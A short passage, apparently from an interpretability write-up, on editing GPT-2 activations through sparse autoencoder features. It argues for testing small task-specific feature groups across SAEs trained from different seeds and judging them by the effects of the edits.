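However, a reproducible subspace can be far too large to edit. In GPT-2, the subspace that contains the unstable features has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole activation, so removing it would destroy much of what the model needs for other tasks. Smaller groups chosen for one task avoid this problem, but their boundaries depend on the selection method, just as a single feature's boundaries depend on the SAE.

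For task editing, small groups of features therefore seem a better choice than single features, provided that we test them in more than one SAE. The test should compare the edits' effects, since two SAEs can represent the same subspace with different features. If the groups chosen for a task in SAEs trained from two different seeds have few features in common, but editing either group lowers the score on that task and leaves the same other tasks intact, the edit doesn't depend on how one SAE divided the activations.
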